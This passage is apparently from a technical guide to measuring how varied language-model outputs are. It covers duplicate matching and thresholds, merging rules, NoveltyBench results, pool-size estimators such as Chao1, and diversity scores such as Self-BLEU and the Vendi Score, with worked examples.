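Yang and colleagues adapt their threshold to the task by setting it at the closest 5% of pairs. This is risky for comparing sets, because if each set has its own threshold, 5% of pairs will be flagged in both a repetitive set and a varied one. Calculating a single threshold from all the sets together avoids this problem.

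### Classifiers and model judges

Kostiuk and colleagues decided against embeddings because a similarity threshold cannot enforce a condition such as "the same people must be involved". A classifier can learn a rule from pairs that people have labelled. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) trained a classifier on 1,000 labelled pairs from the NoveltyBench benchmark. The classifier matched the human labels on 78% of 100 new pairs, with a margin of error of about eight percentage points. Two OpenAI models from 2024, GPT-4o and o1-mini, did worse when prompted to judge the same pairs.

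Accuracy is higher when the answers are short facts. *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2026) cites audits in which model judges grouped such answers with about 94% accuracy. Most of the errors came from splitting wordy refusals into separate groups. It is much clearer whether two texts name the same city than whether two pieces of advice amount to the same thing, so this figure does not apply to options.

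Another rule treats two answers as the same if each implies the other. "Tell B and HR" implies "tell B", but "tell B" doesn't imply "tell B and HR", so they count as different options, as they do for Kostiuk and colleagues. *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) compares this rule and several others with human groupings. It gives a separate score for questions where people put all the answers into one group, which matters because a method that merges everything would get a perfect score on them.

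Yang and colleagues warn that a model judge's verdicts may also change from one run to the next, or when someone adds or reorders items. Schaeffer and colleagues checked for inconsistency by having a separate model instance relabel 100 metaphors from each of two pools without seeing the first labels. After they merged synonyms, its main label agreed with the first labelling for all 100 metaphors from one pool and 96 from the other. Since models did both labellings, the check shows consistency but not agreement with people.

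### Why rare errors produce many false duplicates

A set of 100 options has 100 × 99 / 2 = 4,950 pairs. Suppose 50 of these pairs are true duplicates, and a matcher finds all 50 but also wrongly flags 2% of the other 4,900. It then flags 148 pairs, 98 of them wrongly, so its precision is 50/148, or 34%.

The matcher's accuracy would still be 98%. A matcher that never flagged any pair as the same would reach 99%, since 4,900 of the 4,950 pairs are different. *In Search of an Entity Resolution OASIS* (2017) advises against using accuracy when matches are rare, and instead uses a measure based on precision and recall. The paper is about *entity resolution*, the similar problem of finding database records that refer to the same person, company or object.

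The number of pairs grows roughly with the square of the number of options. If a matcher wrongly marks 2% of pairs of different options as duplicates, it produces at most one false duplicate on average among the 45 pairs in a list of ten options, but almost 10,000 among the roughly 500,000 pairs in a pool of 1,000. A matcher that works well on short lists can therefore fail on a large pool.

Error rates also depend on which pairs the test includes. On the 300 pairs described above, the scores of Kostiuk and colleagues' matcher imply that it wrongly matched about 9% of the pairs that were actually different. In another test, with 10,841 pairs of different components from the same Reddit posts, it wrongly matched only 0.5%. In the example of 100 options, these rates would produce about 440 and 25 false duplicates. The 300 pairs were evidently not typical, because almost a quarter of them were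 true matches, whereas the study's overlap scores imply that the matcher accepted only about one in 500 of all pairs of model and Reddit components.

A labelled test set can also make precision look higher than it is. In *Estimating the Performance of Entity Resolution Algorithms*, Binette, York and colleagues (2022) simulated an algorithm with a true precision of 52%. They tested it in the usual way, by picking some entities at random and collecting all records of each. The precision estimates were always above 80% and usually close to 100%.

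The same thing would happen with options. If a researcher picks 10% of the distinct ideas and collects all versions of each, the sample keeps about 10% of the true duplicate pairs but only about 1% of the false ones, because a false pair involves two different ideas and both have to be picked. In the example above, about five true duplicates and one false one would remain, so precision would appear to be 83% instead of 34%.

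### From matching pairs to a count

Even an exact count of duplicate pairs does not determine the number of distinct options. Among 100 options, 50 duplicate pairs could be 50 separate pairs, which would leave 50 distinct options. They could also be ten versions of the same option, which form 45 pairs, plus five separate pairs, which would leave 86 distinct options.

Counting is harder when the matches are inconsistent. Consider three options:

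- A: Talk to the neighbour.
- B: Talk to the neighbour and offer to walk the dog.
- C: Offer to walk the dog.

A judge might well match A with B and B with C, but not A with C. A similarity threshold can give the same inconsistent result. If A and C each have a similarity of exactly 0.8 to B, their similarity to each other can be as low as 2 × 0.8² − 1 = 0.28, which is less than the 0.36 between the heated mug and the desk lamp.

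The count for these three options depends on the merging rule and sometimes on the order of the list:

| Merging rule | Order A, B, C | Order B, A, C | Order A, C, B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merge everything that a chain of matches connects | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Count an option as new if it matches no earlier option | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Take the first ungrouped option and merge all ungrouped options that match it; repeat | 2 | 1 | 2 |
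| Merge only if every pair in the group matches | 2 | 2 | 2 |

Meincke and colleagues compared each idea with all earlier ones, as in the second row. *Matchability-Aware Conformal Prediction for Open-Ended Language Model Generation* (2026) uses the method in the third row. The last rule always gives two groups here, but B can be grouped with either A or C.

The order in which options are grouped may matter little in practice. *Functional Entropy* (2026) reshuffled sets of ten computer programs ten times and regrouped them by what the programs did. The scores correlated above 0.94 between runs in 10 of 12 settings, and above 0.82 in the other two. Similar pieces of advice are harder to separate into groups than working programs, so the reshuffling test is worth repeating when an order-dependent rule is used on options.

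Chains are the riskiest rule, because one false match can join two large groups. Pavani, Aluri and colleagues (2026), in *Entity Resolution in Practice*, give the example of a restaurant record that contains only the name "Sakura Sushi". It matches a Sakura Sushi in Portland and another in Seattle, so the two restaurants are merged. A vague option such as "talk to someone about it" could connect unrelated advice in the same way. If the 98 false duplicates in the earlier example fell at random among 100 different options, chains would leave only about 18 groups, one of them with nearly 80 options. In practice, false matches mostly involve options that are already alike, so the damage would usually be smaller.

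In Pavani and colleagues' test on five million records, assigning each record to its single best match gave an F1 of 0.667, and using chains gave 0.002. But on a collection of citations, chains raised F1 from 0.321 to 0.885 because they reunited groups that the cautious method had split. Pavani and colleagues consider chains safe when the cautious method's precision is above 0.9. In their own data, though, chains lowered F1 from 0.889 to 0.771 on a set of place names where that precision was 0.994.

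A matcher that scores well on individual pairs can still fail when its matches are chained together. *TransClean* (2025) reports a matcher whose F1 fell from 81.54 to 0.04, on a scale of 0 to 100, when the evaluation included the matches implied by chains of other matches.

Before merging two groups, Pavani and colleagues compare up to three typical members of one with up to three of the other, and a single failed comparison blocks the merge. This method had the best or joint best F1 on four of their six datasets. Applied to options, this check would keep A and C apart unless a judge matched them directly.

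### Setting a threshold

One person can sort a hundred short options by hand, so a threshold is mainly useful for larger pools or many sets. *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (2026) uses embeddings to select the most similar pairs, then a model to judge only those. The embedding step should select generously, because any pair it excludes is never judged.

To set a threshold, a researcher first writes down the rule of sameness and then has at least two people label a sample of pairs without seeing the similarity scores. The pairs should come from several tasks, since similarity levels differ between requests. A purely random sample would contain hardly any duplicates, so most of the labels should go to borderline pairs. Here is a made-up example with 100 options:

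| Similarity | Pairs | Labelled | Duplicates among labelled | Estimated duplicates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 or more | 30 | 30 | 24 | 24 |
| 0.7 to 0.8 | 120 | 60 | 9 | 18 |
| 0.6 to 0.7 | 600 | 100 | 1 | 6 |
| Below 0.6 | 4,200 | 100 | 0 | 0 |

The last column scales the labels up to all pairs in each band, which gives 48 duplicates in total. A threshold of 0.8 flags 30 pairs, with a precision of 80% (24/30) and a recall of 50% (24/48). A threshold of 0.7 flags 150 pairs, with a precision of 28% and a recall of 88%. Without the scaling, precision and recall at 0.7 would be 37% and 97%. Both are too high because the sample contains a larger share of similar pairs than the full set.

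The recall is still uncertain. Finding no duplicates among 100 pairs is compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%, so the lowest band could contain more than 120 duplicates, which would reduce the recall at 0.7 to about 24%. A better way to find missed duplicates is to pick some options at random and search the whole set for matches to each. Binette and colleagues had two team members do this independently for 100 inventors. The calculation then has to correct for the higher chance of picking an option that has many duplicates.

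The final report should state the rule, the merging method, and the precision and recall. It should also give the number of distinct options at several thresholds, such as 0.7, 0.75, 0.8 and 0.85. If one prompt yields more distinct options than another at every threshold, the result does not depend on which one is used. If the order reverses between 0.75 and 0.8, the researcher should not claim that either prompt gives more variety.

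## Counting distinct options and estimating how many remain

After merging the near-duplicates in a set, a researcher can count the options that are left. This *distinct count* is easy to understand, but it depends on how many options the researcher drew. Suppose 20 new sessions each give one suggestion about the barking dog, with these made-up results:

| Option | Sessions |
|---|---|
| Talk to the neighbour | 8 |
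| Wear earplugs | 4 |
| Run a fan | 2 |
| Report the barking to the city | 2 |
| Offer to walk the dog | 1 |
| Sleep in another room | 1 |
| Find the owner a dog trainer | 1 |
| Bark back | 1 |

The distinct count is 8. Ten sessions with the same model would probably have given a lower count, and a hundred would have given a higher one.

### Cutting sets to the same size

Ecologists have the same problem when they compare the number of species in samples of different sizes. Their remedy, *rarefaction*, is to cut every sample to the size of the smallest. To compare the 20 sessions with another model's ten, a researcher can draw ten of the 20 suggestions at random, count the distinct ones, and average the counts over many draws.

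A formula gives the same average directly. If an option appears c times among N suggestions, the probability that a random sample of n suggestions leaves it out is C(N − c, n) / C(N, n), where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. With N = 20 and n = 10, each option that appeared once is missing from half of such samples, the fan is missing from 24%, and talking to the neighbour is almost never missing. Adding up each option's probability of being present gives an average of 5.5 distinct options. A second model with 6 distinct options in ten sessions would therefore be slightly ahead of the first, even though the first gave 8 in twenty.

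Dividing the number of distinct options by the total number of options does not solve the problem, because the first model would have 55% distinct options in 10 sessions and 40% in 20.

A comparison at one size can still understate a difference that grows in larger sets, as the gap between people and GPT-4o grew in the experiment by Deng and colleagues. Reporting the counts at several sizes is best. Random draws are also unsuitable for shortening a single list, because later items depend on earlier ones. The first ten items of a long list are a fairer match for a list of ten.

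### NoveltyBench

In *NoveltyBench*, Zhang, Diddee and colleagues (2025) have a model answer each of 1,100 prompts ten times, in separate sessions at temperature 1. They wrote 100 of the prompts themselves, in four categories: random choices ("Roll a make-believe 20-sided die"), facts with many right answers ("List a capital city in Africa"), creative writing, and matters of opinion. The other 1,000 come from real conversations with ChatGPT. GPT-4o selected prompts that allow different answers, and its choices agreed with human labels for 85 of 100 prompts.

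Zhang and colleagues count two answers as different only if a user who has seen one would probably benefit from seeing the other. Two stories with the same plot but different character names therefore count as the same. They labelled 1,100 pairs of answers by this rule, trained a small classifier on 1,000 of them and tested it on the other 100. Their paper gives the classifier's accuracy as 79% in the main text and 71% in the appendix. To sort a set of answers, the classifier compares each new answer with one random member of every existing group. The answer joins the first group that matches, or starts a new group if none does. The *distinct score* is the number of groups, from 1 to 10.

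The classifier's errors make the absolute scores hard to interpret. If it wrongly matched two different answers in 20% of comparisons, independently each time, a set of ten different answers would score about 5.5 on average. The rate of false matches is unknown, so a score of 3 does not mean a person would find three different answers.

The *utility score* adds quality and an impatient user. After each answer, the user asks for another with probability p = 0.8 and otherwise stops, so this user sees about four and a half of the ten answers on average. A separate model rates the quality q of each answer from 1 to 10, and a repeat counts as 0. The score is

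utility = (1 − p) / (1 − p¹⁰) × (q₁ + p·q₂ + p²·q₃ + … + p⁹·q₁₀)

The first answer has a weight of 0.224, the second 0.179 and the tenth only 0.030. A model whose answers all have a quality of 8 scores 1.8 if it gives the same answer ten times. If it gives only three distinct answers among the ten, it scores 4.4 when they first appear in positions 1, 2 and 3, but 2.8 when they first appear in positions 1, 5 and 10.

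The 20 models that Zhang and colleagues tested date from 2024 and early 2025:

| Model | Developer | Distinct answers in 10 | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | Meta | 6.74 | 2.81 |
| Gemma 2 2B | Google | 5.66 | 4.63 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Meta | 5.24 | 3.76 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Meta | 5.10 | 3.24 |
| Command R7B | Cohere | 3.58 | 3.35 |
| Gemma 2 9B | Google | 3.25 | 3.93 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | Meta | 3.20 | 3.39 |
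| Gemma 2 27B | Google | 3.03 | 3.77 |
| GPT-4o | OpenAI | 2.88 | 3.27 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite | Google | 2.83 | 3.20 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | Google | 2.81 | 3.17 |
| Command R+ | Cohere | 2.79 | 3.08 |
| Command R | Cohere | 2.68 | 2.98 |
| GPT-4o mini | OpenAI | 2.65 | 3.11 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Meta | 2.49 | 2.87 |
| Gemini 2.0 Pro | Google | 2.25 | 2.64 |
| Claude 3 Opus | Anthropic | 2.04 | 2.67 |
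| Claude 3.5 Haiku | Anthropic | 1.94 | 2.50 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Google | 1.85 | 2.73 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Anthropic | 1.76 | 2.36 |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet did little better than a model that repeats one perfect answer ten times, which would have a utility of 2.24. Llama 3.2 1B gave the most distinct answers, but its utility was only middling because many of them were poor.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that larger models in a family tend to be less diverse. The Gemma 2 models fit this pattern well, as their distinct score falls from 5.66 to 3.03 with increasing size. The Llama models fit it only loosely, because the 405B model scored higher than the 70B one. GPT-4o is also an exception, since it scored higher than GPT-4o mini.

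To provide a human baseline, eight of the researchers answered the 100 prompts they had written. Asked for the best car to get in 2023, they named eight different cars, while five published answers from GPT-4o all recommended the Toyota RAV4 Hybrid. The eight worked or studied at the same university, so a broader group would probably vary more. Three models that gave eight answers in separate sessions varied less than the eight people. When the models instead answered in one conversation and were asked for a different answer each time, they varied about as much as the people did. This agrees with the earlier finding that lists are more varied than separate sessions. Zhang and colleagues point out that one person asked eight times for the best car would probably repeat the same answer too. Repetition between sessions is therefore not always a fault.

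The leaderboard on the NoveltyBench website gives distinct scores exactly 1.00 higher than those in the revised paper for all 20 models, with identical utility scores. The constant difference suggests a counting error that the revised paper corrected. The documentation for Inspect Evals' *NoveltyBench*, a version of the test in a UK government collection, reports 2.62 for GPT-4o mini in December 2025, close to the revised 2.65 and far from the leaderboard's older 3.65. The often-repeated statement that leading models give "fewer than 4" distinct answers in ten comes from the older scores, and the corrected figure is fewer than 3.

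### Scores for current models

The leaderboard's entries all date from March 2025. *Do Semantic Distance Tests Actually Predict Creativity in LLMs?* (2026) collects many models' scores on several benchmarks, including a NoveltyBench score for Claude 3.5 Haiku but none for GPT-5.4. Researchers now mostly use NoveltyBench to test methods for increasing variety, often on small or older models. *Creative Preference Optimization* (Ismayilzada, Laverghetta and colleagues, 2025) used it to check whether training a model for creativity carries over to new tasks. *Diversity in Large Language Models under Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Klypa and Cherednichenko, 2026) used it to compare ways of fine-tuning open models. *Shared Nature, Unique Nurture* (2026) reports that its method raised GPT-4o mini's distinct score by 28%.

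Tests that include 2026 models measure something other than the number of distinct answers each model gives. *The One-Word Census* (2026) measures how far the answers of 105 models depart from one another's, with more bits meaning less conformity. The 53 leading US models average 1.54 bits and the 11 small open models 2.33, which resembles the NoveltyBench ranking. GPT-5.6 Sol scores 1.94, the GPT-6 models between 1.37 and 1.60, and Claude Fable 5.1 1.30. But a model that gives many different answers could still score low if the other models gave the same ones.

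*Design Creativity Bench* (2026) scores the "creative range" of interface designs. Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 0.628, Claude Fable 5.1 0.589 and GPT-6 Astra 0.472. GPT-6 Astra nevertheless met 99.1% of the design criteria, the second-highest share of any model, so doing the task well evidently does not guarantee a wide range. For text options, the closest measure to a count of distinct options from a 2026 model is still Deng and colleagues' count of combinations, in which GPT-5.6 Sol produced fewer than GPT-4o.

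### When the new options run out

A company that generates thousands of ideas needs to know when generating more stops being worthwhile. In 2024, Si and colleagues generated 4,000 research ideas per topic, of which only about 200 were distinct. To prevent repetition, they gave the model the titles of all earlier ideas in each request and told it to avoid them, and they also included ten papers picked at random from a set on the topic. The share of new ideas still fell from batch to batch, and the total number of distinct ideas eventually levelled off.

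A repetitive pool can still contain ideas that experts find novel. Si and colleagues had 79 experts blindly review the model's top-ranked ideas alongside ideas by 49 researchers. The model's ideas scored 5.6 out of 10 for novelty, compared with 4.8 for the researchers', a statistically significant difference. But Si and colleagues could not get many more such ideas by generating another few thousand.

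### Estimating the size of the pool

Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a pond by marking and releasing some, then noting how often marked fish turn up in later catches. The same reasoning applies to ideas, since many repeats suggest a small pool of possible ideas. Kornish and Ulrich, two management researchers, published a way to make this kind of estimate in 2011, and Meincke and colleagues apply it to GPT-4's product ideas.

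Suppose the pool contains T ideas, all equally likely on every draw. One draw misses a particular idea with probability 1 − 1/T, so N independent draws all miss it with probability (1 − 1/T)^N, which is close to e^(−N/T) when T is large. The expected number of distinct ideas is then

u = T × (1 − e^(−N/T))

Since N and u are known, a computer can find T by trial and error. Meincke and colleagues generated about 1,200 ideas per session with a late-2023 version of GPT-4, in five sessions for each of two prompts. With the step-by-step prompt, 11.7% of the ideas were repeats, so u = 1,060. A pool of 4,700 ideas fits, because 4,700 × (1 − e^(−1,200/4,700)) = 1,059. With the basic prompt, 13.8% were repeats, so u = 1,034 and T is about 3,900, while Meincke and colleagues report 3,700. The estimates probably differ because session lengths varied, since an average of about 1,130 ideas per session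 with the same share of repeats would give 3,700.

The estimate is sensitive to small changes in the number of repeats. The two prompts differ by only about 25 repeats per 1,200 ideas, but their values of T differ by 800. The estimate also depends on the rule for merging similar ideas. If a looser threshold doubled the basic prompt's repeats to 27.6%, T would fall from 3,900 to about 1,750. Meincke and colleagues note that T is the number of ideas a particular prompt can produce, not the number that exist.

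### Why uneven odds matter

The formula assumes that every idea is equally likely. Meincke and colleagues found that the most common ideas in a mixed sample of about 1,200 from all their prompts were a collapsible laundry hamper and a portable smoothie maker, which appeared 30 times each, and a bedside caddy, which appeared 25 times. If the sample came from a pool of 4,000 equally likely ideas, each would appear 0.3 times on average. The most frequent idea would typically appear three or four times, and there would be about a 6% chance that any idea appeared five or more times.

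The mixed sample combines the openings of many sessions, where such ideas often occur, so it does not directly test the long sessions. But it shows that ideas pooled from separate sessions are not all equally likely.

Uneven odds make T too low, because common ideas repeat early and often, and the formula gives a smaller T when there are more repeats. Suppose a pool has 10,000 ideas, of which 100 common ones account for half of all draws and the other 9,900 share the rest. The expected number of distinct ideas after 1,200 draws is 682, and the formula would put the pool at about 950, less than a tenth of its true size. After 12,000 draws, the estimate would rise to about 5,100. So if T keeps growing as more ideas come in, the odds are probably uneven.

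The long sessions also break the assumption of independent draws. GPT-4 had all its earlier ideas in the context, which made repeats less likely. This inflates the formula's estimate of the pool, whereas the previous error lowers it. Nobody knows which error is bigger, so 3,700 and 4,700 can't be treated as upper or lower limits.

Another result from the same sessions fits the formula poorly. Meincke and colleagues measured how similar each new idea was to the closest earlier one, and the step-by-step prompt's advantage disappeared after about 750 ideas. If that prompt's pool were 1,000 ideas larger, the difference in repeat rates should still have been growing at that point.

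### Good-Turing and Chao1

Two standard statistical estimators do not require all options to be equally likely. Both use f₁, the number of options that appeared exactly once, and one of them, Chao1, also uses f₂, the number that appeared exactly twice.

The statistician I. J. Good published the *Good-Turing* estimate in 1953 and credited it to Alan Turing. It estimates the probability that the next option will be new as f₁/N. If any one of the N draws had come last, it would have been new only if its option appeared nowhere else in the sample, which is true of f₁ of the draws. In the barking-dog table, four options appeared once in 20 sessions, so the next session has about a 20% chance of adding a new option.

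*Chao1*, which the statistician Anne Chao introduced in 1984, estimates the total number of options as

u + f₁² / (2f₂)

For the barking dog, Chao1 gives 8 + 16/4 = 12, compared with 9 under the equal-odds formula. In the imaginary pool of 10,000 ideas, Chao1 would give about 8,100 after 1,200 draws, which is much closer to the true size than 950.

Chao1 estimates a lower bound on the total number of options. If option i is expected to appear λᵢ times, its probabilities of appearing zero, one and two times are approximately e^(−λᵢ), λᵢe^(−λᵢ) and λᵢ²e^(−λᵢ)/2. Summing these over all options gives the expected values of f₀, f₁ and f₂, the numbers of options seen zero times, once and twice. By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, these expected values satisfy f₁² ≤ 2f₀f₂, so f₀ is at least f₁²/(2f₂), the amount Chao1 adds to the number of options observed. The two are equal when all options are equally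 likely. Otherwise, the expected number of unseen options is higher than this amount, and a model could have thousands of very rare options that no sample of practical size would reveal.

Both estimators depend on rare options, which are the most vulnerable to merging errors. Suppose a judge decides that one of the two fans in the table is a white-noise machine and counts it separately. Then u = 9, f₁ = 6 and f₂ = 1, and Chao1 rises from 12 to 27. A corrected version, u + f₁(f₁ − 1) / (2(f₂ + 1)), is steadier in small samples and also works when f₂ is zero. In this example, it rises from 10 to 16.5. Someone should therefore check by hand that each option that appeared only once is different from all the others.

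Options from the same list are not independent draws, so for lists the sampling unit should be the session. The Good-Turing estimate then uses the number of options that occurred in only one session. If 30 sessions of ten options produce 45 such options, a 31st session should add about 45/30 = 1.5 new ones. Engelmann and Gettys could have used the same method to estimate how many new options a thirteenth student would have added to their pool.

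### Coverage of human ideas

None of these estimates shows whether the model's options include the ones that people would think of. A model might use up its whole pool and still miss most of them. Terwiesch and colleagues measured this *coverage* with the 200 student ideas described earlier. For each student idea, they found the closest idea in a pool from GPT-4o and recorded the distance, while the pool grew in steps from 100 to 1,000 ideas:

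| Ideas in the GPT-4o pool | Mean distance to the closest idea | Largest distance |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.546 | 0.762 |
| 1,000 | 0.478 | 0.711 |

Both distances could only fall or stay the same as the pool grew, because each larger pool contained the smaller one and an extra idea can't make the closest match worse. Coverage, like the distinct count, is therefore comparable only between pools of equal size. In the experiment, the distances fell slowly and showed no sign of levelling off by 1,000 ideas.

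A typical student idea still had no real equivalent among 1,000 ideas from GPT-4o, although Terwiesch and colleagues describe this larger pool as almost reaching human-level coverage. The distance of 0.478 means a similarity of 0.52. Meincke and colleagues, who used embeddings from the same model, described a wristband charger and a storage belt with a similarity of 0.55 as "not too similar". Differences in writing style account for some of the distance, but probably not most of it. If every tenfold increase in the pool reduced the mean distance by the same 0.068, reaching a mean similarity of 0.8 would take roughly ten million ideas. This is a crude extrapolation from two points, but it suggests that generating more ideas with the same prompt is an inefficient way to cover the ideas people have.

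The result also depends on the reference set, because the measure doesn't count a model's good ideas if none of the students had them.

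## Scoring how far apart the options are

A count of distinct options doesn't measure how similar those options are, so researchers also score the differences between them, using their words or embeddings. *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings* (Su, Wegmann and colleagues, 2026) collected 21 embedding scores from several fields and found that they are not named consistently. For example, "remote-clique" means the sum of all pairwise distances in one paper and their mean in another. Anyone who publishes a diversity score should therefore give its formula.

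### Word-overlap scores

An *n-gram* is a run of n consecutive words. *Distinct-n* is the share of n-grams in a set that differ from one another:

distinct-n = number of different n-grams / total number of n-grams

The first two options in the barking-dog list were "Talk to the neighbour about the barking" and "Knock on the neighbour's door and explain that the dog keeps you awake". Together they contain 18 two-word runs, all different if "neighbour's" counts as its own word, so their distinct-2 is 1, the maximum, although they give the same advice. "Ask the neighbour to keep the dog inside at night" and "Ask the neighbour to keep the dog outside at night" give opposite advice, but their distinct-2 is only 11/18, or 0.61. All word-overlap scores have this weakness because they measure wording rather than meaning.

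Distinct-n also falls as the amount of text grows, since common words keep coming back. In Wu and Farnia (2026), *Do Large Language Models Capture the Diversity in their Training Data?*, distinct-2 for fragments from one source was 0.77 with 10,000 fragments and 0.71 with 20,000. A length-corrected version, *expectation-adjusted distinct*, divides by the number of different words that a random text of the same length would contain:

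corrected distinct-1 = u / (V × (1 − (1 − 1/V)^C))

Here u is the number of different words, C the total number of words and V the size of the vocabulary. The denominator is the equal-odds formula for a pool of ideas, with words in place of ideas. It has the same flaw, because it treats all words as equally likely when "the" is far more common than "earplugs". The correction also does little for short lists. With a vocabulary of 10,000, the denominator for a 100-word list is 99.5, almost the same as the word count.

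*Self-BLEU* adapts BLEU, a score for machine translation. BLEU finds the share of a text's words that also occur in a reference text, and does the same for runs of two, three and four words. It then multiplies the four shares, takes the fourth root, and applies a penalty if the text is shorter than the reference:

BLEU = penalty × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^(1/4)

Self-BLEU scores each option with the other options as references and averages the results, so a high value means more repetition. For the inside and outside versions of the advice above, the shares of matching one-, two-, three- and four-word runs are 9/10, 7/9, 5/8 and 4/7, and their geometric mean is 0.71. The two ways of talking to the neighbour score 0 because they have no four-word run in common. Most pairs of short options would also score 0, so Self-BLEU is a poor choice for them.

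*Compression ratio* requires no comparison of pairs. The researcher joins all the texts into one file and compresses it with a program such as gzip, which replaces repeated strings with short pointers to their earlier occurrence:

compression ratio = original size / compressed size

A higher compression ratio means more repetition. A paraphrase shares few strings with the original, so it compresses poorly and looks like new material. A variant of this measure replaces every word with its part of speech before compressing the text, which exposes repeated sentence patterns.

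### Which word scores agree with one another

*Standardizing the Measurement of Text Diversity* (Shaib, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2025) recommends reporting compression ratio, Self-BLEU and *self-repetition* together, because they correlate only weakly or moderately with each other. Self-repetition counts how many other texts contain each four-word run in a given text, sums these counts, adds 1 and takes the logarithm. The score is the average of this value over all texts.

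The recommendation is based on summaries that six models from around 2023 wrote of 500 news articles from each of two collections. Compression ratio correlated moderately to strongly with most of the other n-gram scores, so there is little reason to report those too. It correlated weakly with Self-BLEU and with a score based on BERTScore, which compares texts using the embeddings of their words. Shaib and colleagues advise against BERTScore because it hardly varied between sources.

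Self-BLEU has much the same problem. In one of the two collections, seven of the nine sources (six models and three kinds of human text) had a Self-BLEU of 0.003 or lower. Its correlations there depend almost entirely on the other two sources, so they are weak evidence that Self-BLEU adds independent information. The correlations could also be quite different for options, because options for one request share a topic and much of its vocabulary, while summaries of different articles differ in topic.

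The scores agreed better on essays of nearly equal length. People wrote these alone or with one of two OpenAI models, and the three groups' average lengths ranged from 370 to 375 words. The essays people wrote alone were the most varied by all five scores that Shaib and colleagues reported.

### Embedding scores

Embedding scores are calculated from the distance d between two options, which is one minus the cosine similarity of their embeddings. *Anchorless Diversification for Parallel LLM Ideation* (Ibrahim, Azad and Baten, 2026) uses five such scores. In the table, n is the number of options and dᵢⱼ is the distance between options i and j.

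| Score | Formula | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Mean pairwise distance | 2/(n(n − 1)) × sum of dᵢⱼ over all pairs | A few near-duplicates barely change it |
| Nearest-neighbour distance | 1/n × sum of each option's distance to the closest other option | It is 0 for five identical pairs and also for ten identical options |
| Distance to the centre | 1/n × sum of distances to the most central option | It depends heavily on one option |
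| Minimum spanning tree length | 1/(n − 1) × sum of the links in the tree | Two tight groups score low even if they are far apart |
| Entropy over clusters | −1/log K × sum of pₖ log pₖ | It depends on the clustering and ignores distances between clusters |

The most central option is the one with the smallest total distance to all the others. A minimum spanning tree starts with a link between the two closest options, then repeatedly adds the shortest link that joins two unconnected parts until all the options are connected. A tree of n options has n − 1 links. Ibrahim and colleagues report the average link length, while Su and colleagues define the score as the total length, which grows with the number of options.

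To measure entropy over clusters, an algorithm first groups all the answers to a request, from every source, into K clusters by their embeddings. The score is calculated from pₖ, the share of one set's options in cluster k. It is 0 if all the set's options are in one cluster and 1 if they are spread evenly over all K.

Mean pairwise distance has a property that explains its weakness. If every embedding has length 1, and m is the length of their average, then

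mean pairwise distance = n/(n − 1) × (1 − m²)

Two sets of the same size with the same average embedding therefore get the same score, even if the options in one are evenly spread around that average and those in the other form a few tight clumps.

### The Vendi Score

The Vendi Score starts from a table with one row and one column for each option. Each cell contains the similarity between the row's option and the column's option. The diagonal is all 1s because every option is identical to itself. If the options are unrelated, all the other cells are 0, and the score is the number of options, n. If the options are all identical, every cell is 1, and the score is 1. The score is an *effective number*, meaning the number of unrelated, equally common options that would be just as diverse.

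To calculate it, divide every cell by n and find the *eigenvalues* of the resulting matrix, which a standard software function returns. Roughly speaking, each eigenvalue is the share of the set that belongs to one independent theme. Similar options contribute to the same large eigenvalue, and the eigenvalues add up to 1. With λᵢ for the eigenvalues,

Vendi Score = e^(−sum of λᵢ log λᵢ)

*The Vendi Score* (Friedman and Dieng, 2022) takes this formula from ecology, where the same calculation on the shares of each species gives the effective number of species.

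The similarities can also be computed without embeddings. *The Alien Space of Science* (Artiles, Weiss and colleagues, 2026) scored sets of 300 research ideas that each combined three building blocks from a fixed list. The similarity of two ideas was the number of blocks they shared divided by the number of different blocks in the two ideas together, which gives 0, 0.2, 0.5 or 1 for none, one, two or three shared blocks. The paper also reported the proportion of ideas that had at least two blocks in common with another idea, which shows near-duplicates directly.

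An effective number measures how evenly the options are distributed as well as how many distinct options there are. Wu and Farnia counted country names in 20,000 text fragments from a model's training data and in the model's continuations. When the model always chose its most probable token, its continuations included 82 countries, compared with 95 in the training data. But the United Kingdom and the United States accounted for about 40% of the mentions in the continuations, compared with 13% in the training data. The effective number of countries was therefore 27 in the continuations, compared with 54 in the training data.

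*Cousins Of The Vendi Score* (Pasarkar and Dieng, 2023) generalises the score to different *orders*. Order 1 is the Vendi Score above. Order 2 is 1 divided by the sum of the squared eigenvalues, and it gives common options more weight and rare ones less.

### Two worked examples

Suppose a model generates four options: "talk to the neighbour" twice, "wear earplugs", and "report the barking to the city". The distance between two options is 0 if they are identical and 1 otherwise.

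The four options form six pairs, five at distance 1 and one at 0, so the mean pairwise distance is 5/6, or 0.83. The spanning tree has one link of length 0 and two of length 1, for an average of 2/3, or 0.67. The nearest-neighbour distances are 0, 0, 1 and 1, which average 0.50.

The similarity table for the Vendi Score looks like this:

| | Talk | Talk | Earplugs | Report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
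| Talk | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Talk | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Earplugs | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Report | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Dividing by 4 gives eigenvalues of 0.5 for talking, 0.25 for earplugs, 0.25 for reporting, and 0. The entropy is 0.5 × log 2 + 0.5 × log 4 = 1.04, and e^1.04 = 2.83. This is slightly below the distinct count of 3 because one option takes up half the list.

Now take ten options with one identical pair and no other similarities:

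| Score | Four options | Ten options | Value with no duplicates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean pairwise distance | 0.83 | 0.98 | 1 |
| Minimum spanning tree length | 0.67 | 0.89 | 1 |
| Nearest-neighbour distance | 0.50 | 0.80 | 1 |
| Distance to the centre | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.75 and 0.90 |
| Entropy over clusters | 0.75 | 0.94 | 1 |
| Vendi Score | 2.83 | 8.71 | 4 and 10 |
| Distinct count | 3 | 9 | 4 and 10 |

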